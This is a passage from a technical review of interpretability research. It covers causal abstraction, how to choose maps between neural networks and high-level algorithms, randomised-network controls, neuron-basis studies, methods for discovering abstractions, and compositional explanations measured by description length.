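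The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must supply the name Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm scored 100 percent on untrained models of every size.

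The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task, but its proof suggests how they can score so highly. Swapping coordinates between two different inputs creates a new combination, and the map can assign that combination to a state with the right answer even if the model gets both inputs wrong.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The model began to master the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect scores from the start. The scores for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and approached 100 percent only at the end. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

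Researchers face the non-linear representation dilemma when they choose which maps to allow between a network and a high-level model. They may miss variables that the network stores in another form if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow every map, a match is no evidence that the network implements the model. There is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in between.

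### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers had a similar argument long before. On an early account, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping turns the system's successive states into those of the computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that such mappings are too easy to find. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states, and we can label them as the steps of any program.

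David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way. The labels on the rock cover only what happened to it, so they do not specify what would have happened if one part had been in a different state.

Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues is a stronger version of the objection, because the matches it produces have separate parts and give the right results under interventions. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that matches it in this way, but argue that not every true claim of this kind explains something. Even a contrived map specifies exactly how to change the network's state to get the output that the algorithm predicts, so it is sufficient for control.

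Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a circuit for the equality task that computes the final answer in one step and separately records whether w = x. Nothing in the circuit computes whether y = z, but we can recover it, because y = z exactly when the record and the answer agree. To make "w = x" false while leaving "y = z" unchanged, we flip both the record and the answer. Every such intervention has the effect the two-equality algorithm predicts. Many people would still say that the circuit does not use this algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues attribute that intuition to our standards for good explanations.

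### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without any change of coordinates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough for them to try every group of neurons and every circuit (a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs).

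Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. Some start with an algorithm and search the network for its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms, and each reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy in several different places in the network. Others first find a circuit that can do the task by itself and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

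Some of this variety is harmless. If we reverse which activations of a neuron count as true, an AND gate becomes a NAND gate (true unless both inputs are true), and we can adjust the next gate to compensate. But XOR can also be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two methods have different intermediate steps, so anyone who wants to edit a step needs to know which method the network uses.

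*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes such ambiguity to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification occurs when the class of possible explanations is so flexible that many of them fit the data, and the remedy is to restrict the class. Overdetermination occurs when a network has several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour, and the remedy is to perform more kinds of intervention.

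In the paper's minimal example of overdetermination, A and B both copy an input X, and the output is true if A or B is true. A circuit that lacks one of the two components treats that component as permanently false.

| Circuit | Right without intervention | Right under do(A = true) | Right under do(B = true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | yes | yes | no |
| B only | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

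All three circuits match the network's ordinary outputs perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between A and B, because they play identical roles. We can choose between the circuits by intervening. Under do(A = true), the network's output is always true, but the circuit with only B still copies X.

Adding interventions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, but does not always reduce it to one. In the three-neuron adding network, the three algorithms pass every swap of their own variables, so more swaps of the same kind won't distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers in this position report all the remaining explanations instead of choosing one.

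### Allowing only linear maps

The most common way to avoid empty matches is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that the next layer of a network can easily use information stored in linear form. Geiger and colleagues list many cases where researchers used linear maps to find variables in language models, in tasks from arithmetic to factual recall. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do, encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude.

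Restricting the maps to linear ones rules out the construction in the theorem, because a linear map cannot contain an arbitrary table of answers, but it still allows the rival explanations of the three-neuron adding network, whose maps are all linear.

Distributed alignment search is stricter because it uses only orthogonal maps, which cannot stretch the activations. When h3 = b, an orthogonal map gives a + b a perfect score, but no orthogonal map does the same for b + c. The result for b + c depends on what the unused neuron h3 holds and how large its values are, although neither affects what the network does. If h3 holds √2(b − a) instead of b, swapping along the direction (3, −1, √2) supports b + c on every pair of inputs, while the direction (1, 1, 0) still supports a + b.

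### Demanding that the match extend to new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. People usually want to know how a network will behave on untried inputs, after further training, and on tasks without precise boundaries, not just on a fixed list of inputs. For example, if a model checks whether a price lies between two limits, the same algorithm should describe it whether the prices are in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. According to research they cite, variables located with linear maps help predict whether a model will answer such variants correctly.

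A generalisation test exposed the empty matches in the Pythia models. The non-linear maps had scored well on held-out pairs of sentences, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. The algorithm refers only to the order of the names, so a map that had found the algorithm's variable should have worked for any names. Testing on held-out pairs is therefore too weak if the same names appear in training and testing.

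The rival algorithms for the adding network would pass this test, since their maps work for all numbers. A new kind of input might distinguish them. Suppose the network also accepts numbers written as words, which set h1 and h2 correctly but leave h3 at 0. The outputs are still right. With "one, two, three" as the base and "four, five, seven" as the source, swapping a + b still gives 12, but swapping b + c gives 10 instead of 13. If the fault were in h2 instead, swapping a + b or b + c would give wrong results, and only swapping a + c would work.

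The output depends on neither h2 nor h3, so an error in either neuron would not affect the network's performance, and further training would produce no signal to correct it. Geiger and colleagues make the related point that an algorithm is a good guide to new behaviour only if the network stores the algorithm's variables in a form native to how the network works. It can be hard to tell in advance whether it does, and a successful test on new names or currencies supports the explanation only for changes of that kind.

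### Comparing with untrained networks

The name of the "dead salmon" paper comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. An explanation of a network with random weights is a similar false positive, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for it. Apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and compute

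p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely produce such a high score. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a flexible map scored 100 percent on the trained network and on all 20 copies, p would be 21/21 = 1, and the perfect score would be no evidence that training had produced the algorithm.

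The paper applies the test to probes, with 100 randomised copies in each experiment:

- Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than chance. In no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from that of the randomised copies.
- When probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the copies.
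- In a Pythia model, a probe on the initial word vectors explained about 45 percent of the variation in the locations of places. Passing these vectors through randomised layers reduced the figure to about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

A layer that fails to beat the copies may still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word vectors, and it survives random processing. The comparison measures what training has added, which someone needs to know before crediting the network with a learned algorithm.

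As alternatives to full randomisation, researchers can use controls that randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from early in training. These controls need no retraining, and some take no more compute than running the network once.

However, an explanation can do better than the control and still be wrong. A copy of the adding network with random weights would output some other combination of a, b and c. No linear map could give the right total for every pair of inputs, because swapping an input with itself leaves the wrong output unchanged. The algorithm that starts with a + b and the one that starts with b + c would therefore both do better on the original network than on its random copies, so the control would not help us choose between them.

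### Returning to single neurons

The strictest option is to allow no change of coordinates and look for variables only in neurons or groups of neurons. There is then no trained map that could overfit. The restriction also fits how networks compute, since they apply their non-linear function to each neuron separately, not to arbitrary directions. In the three-neuron adding network, it rules out all the two-step algorithms but not the one that adds the three numbers in one step, with h1 as the total.

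Most researchers had given up on single neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which was usually explained by superposition. Several groups challenged this view of neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits.

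In October, Cammarata made a bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Cammarata also argues that apparently unrelated jobs often develop from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

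Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published a more technical study in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined a related Qwen model in which only some groups of neurons, called experts, are active for each word. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in these experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons, which another model used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions could also be used to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

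*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, which seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a fact rarely depends on a single neuron.

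Other results from the same month are less favourable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. An explanation that lists these neurons would therefore get longer as models grow. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects some of the Goodfire results to carry over to companies' unpublished architectures, but notes that outsiders can't check.

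In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons. They found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Most of this evidence concerns whether a neuron has a role that people can describe. An algorithm's variable may still be spread over several neurons, each with a clear role of its own. In the equality task, for example, a search limited to individual neurons would have missed the variables found using a rotation.

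The restriction also does not guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found their competing explanations of XOR by searching groups of neurons, without rotating the activations.

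## Finding a high-level model when none is given

So far, people have proposed every high-level model and used the tests only to accept or reject it. This works for adding three numbers, because people know several ways to do that. But as Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, nobody can list candidate algorithms for a task that people do not fully understand, such as predicting how proteins fold. The alternative is to derive the high-level variables from the low-level system.

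### Merging values that have the same effects

Xia and Bareinboim build a constructive abstraction by sorting the low-level variables into clusters, one for each high-level variable, and then sorting each cluster's possible values into classes, one for each value of the high-level variable. In a study of diet and body weight, for example, carbohydrates, fat and protein could form a cluster called calories. Two meals belong to the same class if 4C + 9F + 4P is the same for both, where C, F and P are the amounts in grams.

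Their algorithm takes the low-level mechanisms and both groupings, and builds the high-level model as follows:

1. Keep the exogenous variables and their probabilities.
2. To compute a high-level variable, pick any low-level values from the classes that its parents are in.
3. Run the cluster's low-level mechanisms on those values and translate the result with τ.

Picking any of the merged values is safe only if they all have the same effects, which is called the abstract invariance condition. When this condition holds, the high-level model agrees with the low-level one on every question that can be translated between them, including counterfactual questions. For the cancer drug given in two doses, the algorithm gives the correct recovery rate of 50 percent under do(treated = 1).

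Someone who knows the mechanisms can also derive the classes by working backwards from the outcome. Two values of a cluster belong to the same class if they lead to the same outcome for every setting of the other variables. In the petition where voter 1 counts double, two ways for the first group to vote have the same effect, whatever the other 66 people do, exactly when they add the same number to the total. The 8,589,934,592 ways for the group to vote therefore fall into 35 classes, numbered 0 to 34. This method finds, without guessing, the corrected counts that repaired the abstraction earlier.

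The result still depends on which variables share a cluster. In the network that adds three numbers, suppose the two hidden neurons form one cluster. The output copies h1, so all states with the same h1 fall into the same group, and the resulting model adds the three numbers in a single step. To get a + b as a variable, someone has to choose the coordinates (h1 + h2)/2 and (h1 − h2)/2 and put them in separate clusters.

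Comparing values one by one also becomes impossible for large clusters. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of a 128 × 128 image with 256 possible shades per pixel, which can take 256^16,384 values.

### Learning from data

Xia and Bareinboim prove that, if the mechanisms are unknown, classes are certain to meet the condition only if each contains a single value. For instance, 20 grams of protein and 20 grams of carbohydrates provide the same calories, but they could not be merged if body mass depended only on protein, because they would then have different effects.

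Even with suitable classes, the data may not determine the high-level model. Xia and Bareinboim's second algorithm takes the data, a cluster DAG and a causal question. It trains two causal models that use neural networks as mechanisms, and each model must fit the graph and reproduce the data. Training pushes the answer as high as possible in one model and as low as possible in the other. If the two answers agree, they are correct, but if they differ, the data and the graph do not determine the answer.

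In the cancer study, when the high-level model omits wealth, models that fit the data equally well can predict a recovery rate of 95 percent or 29 percent if everyone took both doses. Adding wealth as a third high-level variable leaves only the correct answer of 50 percent.

For images, Xia and Bareinboim also learn τ, training it together with a network that reconstructs each image from its high-level values. They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, in data where most 0s were red. When they set the digit to 0 by intervention, their model correctly generated 0s in many colours, while a model without causal structure generated much the same images as if it had merely observed a 0. However, because the whole image can be reconstructed from its high-level values, this τ changes the coordinates without merging any values, so it may not make the description shorter.

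### Summaries that lose relevant information

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the theory to summaries that merge values with different effects. In its example, two insurance companies of equal size sell three plans.

| Plan | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 | Chance that a claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cheap) | 40% | 10% | 0.9 |
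| B (cheap) | 10% | 40% | 0.1 |
| C (expensive) | 50% | 50% | 0.9 |

For an analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive", do(plan = cheap) could mean plan A or plan B. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as a random choice between them. Each low-level value c that fits the high-level value v has the probability

P(c | τ(c) = v, parents),

which is how often c occurs among the values that fit v, given the values of the parents. At company 1, four in five cheap plans are plan A, so a claim under a cheap plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2 the figure is 0.26, and the average over both companies is 0.5.

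Their algorithm splits each variable into a part that the summary keeps and a part that it loses. The lost part becomes an exogenous variable with the probabilities above. They prove that the resulting model, called a projected abstraction, gives the right answer to every high-level question under this interpretation of interventions.

The causal graph must also change. In the low-level model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. After the merger, knowing the company helps predict whether a cheap plan will pay, so the high-level graph needs an extra arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim tested this on images of coloured digits, reducing each image to "light" or "dark". A model without the extra arrow failed to learn the right answer regardless of how much data it had, while the error of a model with the arrow kept falling as data increased.

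A drawback of this approach is that the predicted effect depends on how people usually carry out the intervention. If company 1 stopped selling plan A, the success rate for its cheap plans would drop from 0.74 to 0.1, even though no plan had changed. In the simplified model of heart disease described earlier, the method gives a risk of 0.5 under do(Total = 1), where Total is total cholesterol. This is the average risk among people whose total is 1, but it is wrong both for a diet that raises only LDL and for one that raises only HDL.

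### Discovering variables without a hypothesis

All these methods need someone to choose the clusters. Saulus and colleagues try to learn the high-level variables as well, using only low-level measurements. They note that most earlier methods for learning abstractions need data or distributions from both levels, and that one method instead builds the high-level model around an outcome chosen in advance.

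They assume that the low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor is a function of some low-level variables and influences others. For example, factor P might depend on neurons 1 and 2 and influence neurons 4 and 5, while factor Q depends on neurons 2 and 3 and influences neurons 5 and 6. In the table, a 1 means that the neuron in the row influences the neuron in the column.

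| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We can recover the factors from this table. Neuron 1 influences only P, so its row shows everything that P influences. Neuron 3's row shows the same for Q. The row for neuron 2 combines the other two rows, so we don't need another factor to explain it. Similarly, the columns for neurons 4 and 6 show which neurons influence each factor. Saulus and colleagues call neurons that connect to a single factor anchors. They prove that if every factor has one anchor on each side, the table determines the factors except for their numbering.

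They also prove that the factors form an exact transformation of the low-level model for any distribution of the exogenous variables. τ computes each factor from the neurons it depends on. But ω usually maps fixing a neuron to a change in how factors are computed, which doesn't give full control over a factor. For example, fixing neurons 1 and 2 sets P to a definite value, but it also changes how Q is computed, because Q depends on neuron 2 too. The factors' values also have no fixed scale, so if each factor is a linear function of the neurons, one can recover it only up to stretching and shifting.

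In practice nobody has the table, so the method learns it together with the mechanisms. It maximises the probability that the learned mechanisms assign to the measurements, leaving out any variable set by intervention. The learned graph must have no cycles and a limited number of connections, and every factor must have its anchors.

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. For each system they trained 60 models and, among those that met the constraints, kept the one that best predicted held-out data. When at least one side of the mechanisms was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, though even a random rotation of the true factors scored between 0.64 and 0.70 in a subset of these tests. When both sides were non-linear, the correlation was 0.63.

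They then trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The method extracted three factors from the activations of all 96 hidden neurons. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 5 or 7. The corresponding linear correlations were 0.41 and 0.03.

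This comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because a factor that merely stored the network's final answer would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3, but none with divisibility by 5. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, which is the best evidence for a separate step. The score for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32, so these networks may do something else. Saulus and colleagues suggest they might use a shortcut that works only up to a million.

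The researchers did not intervene on the factors to see whether the networks' answers changed as predicted, so all of this evidence is observational. They also had to specify the number of factors. Every neuron in such a network usually feeds every neuron in the next layer, so the true table is almost all 1s. But the limit on connections forces the method to learn a sparser table, and the theorems' guarantees do not apply to it.

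### When a change of coordinates preserves the abstraction

Two training runs on the same data can represent a concept in different coordinates. Some learning methods recover only blocks of coordinates: they determine which coordinates belong together but not what each one means. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether that is enough for a constructive abstraction. They assume that

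- both models are deterministic;
- an exact constructive abstraction is already known, with one block for each high-level variable;
- every intervention sets whole blocks.

Under these assumptions, any invertible change within each block is harmless, and so is moving coordinates to new positions, as long as we keep track of which concept each one belongs to. Any other invertible change of the whole representation breaks at least one constructive abstraction that the blocks could support.

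The adding network shows both cases. Let m1 = a + b and m2 = c be two blocks of one coordinate each. Doubling m1 changes little, since do(m1 = 9) becomes do(2·m1 = 18). But returning to the original neurons, h1 = m1 + m2 and h2 = m1 − m2, mixes the blocks. The same intervention then sets the neurons to (9 + c, 9 − c), which depends on the input c instead of being constant.

A particular abstraction can remain valid when blocks are mixed. Suppose a block contains two bits and the concept is whether they differ. Flipping both bits whenever a bit in another block is 1 mixes the blocks but does not change whether the two bits differ. The theorem concerns changes that are safe for every abstraction, which is what one needs before knowing which abstraction will be useful.

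Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the result with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference model and ten others on artificial data, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They then changed a concept in the reference model, translated the edit into each of the four, and compared the output with the correct one. The error was at most 0.012, slightly above the 0.007 to 0.008 for reconstruction without an edit. But they needed labelled examples to match blocks with concepts, so the theorem helps researchers transfer an abstraction from one representation to another, but not discover one.

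### Keeping what matters far away

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues instead that a good summary of part of a system keeps whatever is relevant to distant parts and discards the rest. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor make no difference a few microns away, except through the numbers they represent. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can likewise treat other stars as points, because only their total mass, position and motion matter at that distance.

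For prediction, the requirement on a summary f(X) is

P(X_far | X) = P(X_far | f(X)),

where X_far stands for any variables that are not near X. Variables near X may depend on details that f leaves out, and one averages over them. The causal version requires that P(X_far | do(X = x)) be the same for all values x with the same summary. This resembles the abstract invariance condition, except that merged values may have different effects nearby.

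The two versions can select different summaries, as in the adding network with the third neuron, h3 = b, which does not affect the output. Here both the inputs and the output count as far from the hidden layer. Changing the hidden neurons affects only the output, so the causal version keeps only h1. But the three neurons together also reveal the inputs, so the predictive version keeps all three.

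The causal version can be too strict. *Public Static*, Wentworth's later overview, gives the example of a fluid. Nobody expects the laws of fluid flow to hold after someone pushes all the molecules in a small region into one corner. The requirement can be weakened by picking the low-level state at random from those that fit the summary, much as Xia and Bareinboim do with the cheap insurance plans.

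If the criterion holds for every part of a system, and both levels have causal graphs without cycles, then a causal graph that correctly describes the summaries of parts far from one another is also correct for the detailed parts. This follows from two results about such parts. If two summaries are independent given some others, the detailed parts are independent given the details of those others. And an intervention on one part changes the probabilities of another part's details only if it changes the probabilities of that other part's summary. For example, a graph that correctly shows how a computer's units influence one another in terms of numbers is still correct when the units are described in terms of voltages.

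The result does not extend to nearby parts, and other graphs may fit equally well. It covers feedback loops only if one draws a separate copy of the system for each moment in time. It also does not explain why the concepts people use should meet the criterion.

The criterion also needs a definition of "near", which Wentworth leaves to the application. A mistaken choice can cause serious problems. One reader of Wentworth's original post brought up Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses a row of computer memory so often that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The details of the charge then affect how software behaves, even though the software should have counted as far away.

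In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth restates the idea without referring to distance, saying that a good summary contains information that one can learn from many places and use in many places. For example, any patch of a gear's metal reveals the gear's rotation speed, and the speed predicts the motion of every other patch. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops this into conditions under which two agents with different models can translate their concepts into each other's. The paper calls a variable that meets these conditions a natural latent. It is the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between the observed parts, and the largest that those parts represent redundantly. The paper suggests that many learning systems represent such variables, but presents this as an intuition. Even when a natural latent exists, someone still has to find which part of a network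 represents it.

### Choosing the questions

*Public Static* defines the ideal high-level model as the one that keeps exactly the information needed to answer a given set of queries. The article also warns that if one can choose the queries afterwards, anything counts as a map of anything else. Requiring the model to answer queries about everything far away avoids this problem, but someone must first decide what counts as far away. The other methods rely on similar decisions about which outcomes matter, which variables to measure or which concepts to label.

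Different questions lead to different models of the same system. In the original petition, where every vote counts once, the 99 votes can be reduced to models of very different sizes.

| Question | What to keep of the votes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Did the petition pass? | whether the total exceeds 49 | 2 |
| How close was the result? | the total | 100 |
| How much support came from each group? | three group counts | 39,304 |
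| Whom should the campaign visit again? | every vote | 2^99 |

Length alone cannot determine which model to use, because choosing the shortest would always favour the question that needs the least information. The right model of the adding network also depends on the question. One variable, the total, is enough to control the output, but changing a + b while leaving c alone requires two.

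## Dividing a model into parts that can each be explained

One can keep everything the system computes and look for a better way to divide it up, instead of choosing what to leave out. Each part then gets its own explanation. The meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts and how they connect, a principle called compositionality that is commonly attributed to the logician Gottlob Frege.

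### Structure, implementation and meaning

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) applies the principle to AI models by separating a model's structure from its semantics. The structure is a string diagram, and the semantics is the set of concrete processes that implement the diagram's boxes. A functor connects the two. Decision trees and neural networks have this form, as causal models do.

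A model can also be given an interpretation, which has two layers. The abstract interpretation names wires and boxes, and the concrete interpretation names particular values and processes. In one example, a model predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler runs, these determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. The abstract interpretation labels one wire "sprinkler", and the concrete interpretation labels that wire's values, with 0 meaning off and 1 meaning on. The concrete interpretation of a value depends on which wire it is on, because 0.5 might be a brightness on one wire and a size on another.

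Interpretations can be partial. Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if every wire and every box has a meaning.

### Decision trees and transformers

A decision tree meets this standard because a reader can understand each of its questions without looking at the others. One example predicts bike rentals, starting with whether at most 400 days have passed since the start of 2011. If so, the next question is whether at most 100 days have passed. If more than 400 have, the next question is whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. Each of the four possible pairs of answers leads to its own prediction.

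A linear model computes w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b. Each weight determines how strongly one input affects the output, and b is a fixed starting value. The model is interpretable if the inputs are things like age and salary, but not if they are unlabelled activations inside a network.

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has an equally exact diagram. The transformer turns each word into a vector. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from every vector, compares queries with keys, and uses the results to set how much of each value to pass on. Only the words have meanings from the start, so we can draw the whole diagram without knowing what most of its wires represent.

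Researchers can try to supply the missing meanings after training, but Tull and colleagues doubted that this would succeed. They cited the argument that there is no reason to expect a network to use the same concepts as people. Some training methods also make it less likely to store a concept in one place, for example by switching off random neurons. They added that labelling the parts takes a lot of work. That objection has weakened since 2024, because AI agents can now write descriptions of individual neurons, as Goodfire's did in 2026.

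When all the parts have meanings, people can use the diagram to explain outputs, for instance by removing or replacing a box, as with causal models. The most ambitious kind, a rewrite explanation, applies known equations between parts of the diagram until only the answer is left. Suppose that in a story, Alice is with Bob and Bob is in the garden. If the parts of a language model satisfy an equation under which people who are together are in the same place, one can prove that the model will answer "the garden" when asked where Alice is. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such proofs are feasible in practice.

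### Two interpretations that must agree

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, develop this framework into a way to compare explanations. Write D for the diagram, F for the functor and F(f) for the process that implements a box f. One interpretation, I_S, assigns explanations to the boxes according to their place in the structure. Another, I_C, assigns explanations to processes according to what they do. The two must agree:

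I_S(f) = I_C(F(f)), for every box f.

If researchers used only I_S, they could label an attention head "finds the subject of the sentence" without checking that it does. If they used only I_C and applied it to the whole model, they could not distinguish a calculator that adds repeatedly from one that looks up its answers.

Read literally, the equation gives the same explanation to any two boxes that compute the same function, even if one multiplies a price by 1.2 to add tax and the other multiplies a distance by 1.2 to allow for detours. Tull and colleagues avoid this by letting the concrete interpretation depend on the wire.

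Agreement alone is a weak requirement, since "a mathematical function" is a correct explanation of every box in a neural network. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require each explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild the part it describes. Let I_C* turn an explanation back into a process, and let d measure the distance between two processes. An explanation is compositionally faithful within a tolerance ε if

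d(F(f), I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε, for every box f.

The choice of d determines what a small error means. If d compares processes only on ordinary data, the explanation may still be wrong about interventions even if the error is small, so a causal claim requires a d that covers interventions too.

When ε is 0, rebuilding the parts correctly also rebuilds the whole. Small errors can grow if ε is positive. For example, if the description of one part is off by 0.02 and the next part multiplies its input by 50, the result can be off by 1. Bounding the error of each part therefore bounds the error of the whole model only if we also know how much later parts can magnify errors.

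### Description length

Many explanations can satisfy these conditions, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They adapt the minimum description length principle from statistics, which chooses the hypothesis that minimises the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and then the data with its help. Here the "data" are the model's own function:

L(F(D)) = L(I_S(D)) + L(F(D) | I_S(D)).

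L is length in bits. The first term on the right is the complexity of the explanation. The second measures faithfulness as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation so it matches the model. With noisy data, a statistician has to trade one term against the other. A network's weights are known exactly, so Gauderis and colleagues fix a tolerance and then minimise complexity.

Nobody can directly measure how long an explanation is for a human reader, but we can put an upper limit on it:

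L(I_S(D)) ≤ L(D) + Σ L(F(f)) + L(I_C), summed over all boxes f.

The limit holds because someone who has the wiring, the parts and the rules for interpreting the parts can work out the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues call the first two terms together the representation complexity. It depends only on the model, so a computer can calculate it. The last term, the interpretation complexity, depends on what the reader already understands.

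A refinement redraws a model as a diagram of different parts that computes the same thing, either exactly or within a tolerance. The refinement is compressive if it doesn't increase the representation complexity.

### A matrix that falls into two pieces

Suppose one layer of a network multiplies four inputs by a 4 × 4 weight matrix, and that putting the first and third rows and columns next to each other reveals two separate blocks.

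```
  Original order                    Reordered

       x1    x2    x3    x4              x1    x3    x2    x4
  y1    1     0     1     0         y1    1     1     0     0
  y2    0   0.6     0  -0.8         y3    1    -1     0     0
  y3    1     0    -1     0         y2    0     0   0.6  -0.8
  y4    0   0.8     0   0.6         y4    0     0   0.8   0.6
```

The original matrix has 16 numbers, and the two blocks have 8 in total. The upper block computes the sum and the difference of x1 and x3. The lower block treats x2 and x4 as the coordinates of a point and rotates it by about 53 degrees. No path connects the blocks, so a change to x2 cannot affect y1, and someone can check or edit the rotation without thinking about the sum.

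Trained networks rarely contain exact zeros. If every 0 were 0.01 instead, and the inputs lay between −1 and 1, dropping these small weights would change each output by at most 0.02. The division would then be acceptable at a tolerance of 0.02 but not at 0.01.

We can count bits as in an example by Gauderis and colleagues, with 8 bits for each number and 16 for each box or wire. We also need one bit for each input and output to record which block it belongs to.

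| Description | Numbers | Boxes and wires | Membership of blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 4 × 4 matrix | 128 | 48 | 0 | 176 |
| Two 2 × 2 blocks | 64 | 96 | 8 | 168 |

Halving the numbers saves only 8 bits overall, because the divided model needs more wiring. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each element matters less than which description is shorter, but in a case this small, changing those assignments can change which one is shorter. At fewer than 7 bits per number, the single matrix would be shorter. The difference is clearer for larger matrices. Splitting a 64 × 64 matrix into two equal blocks removes 2,048 numbers, while the number of boxes and wires still rises only from three to six.

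### Existing methods as refinements

Gauderis and colleagues place existing interpretability methods on a scale according to how closely the new parts must follow the old ones.

| Method | What has to stay the same | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that affect an output | nothing, since there are no parts | different mechanisms that compute the same function |
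| Studies of attention heads | the model's own components | units that are smaller than a component or cross several |
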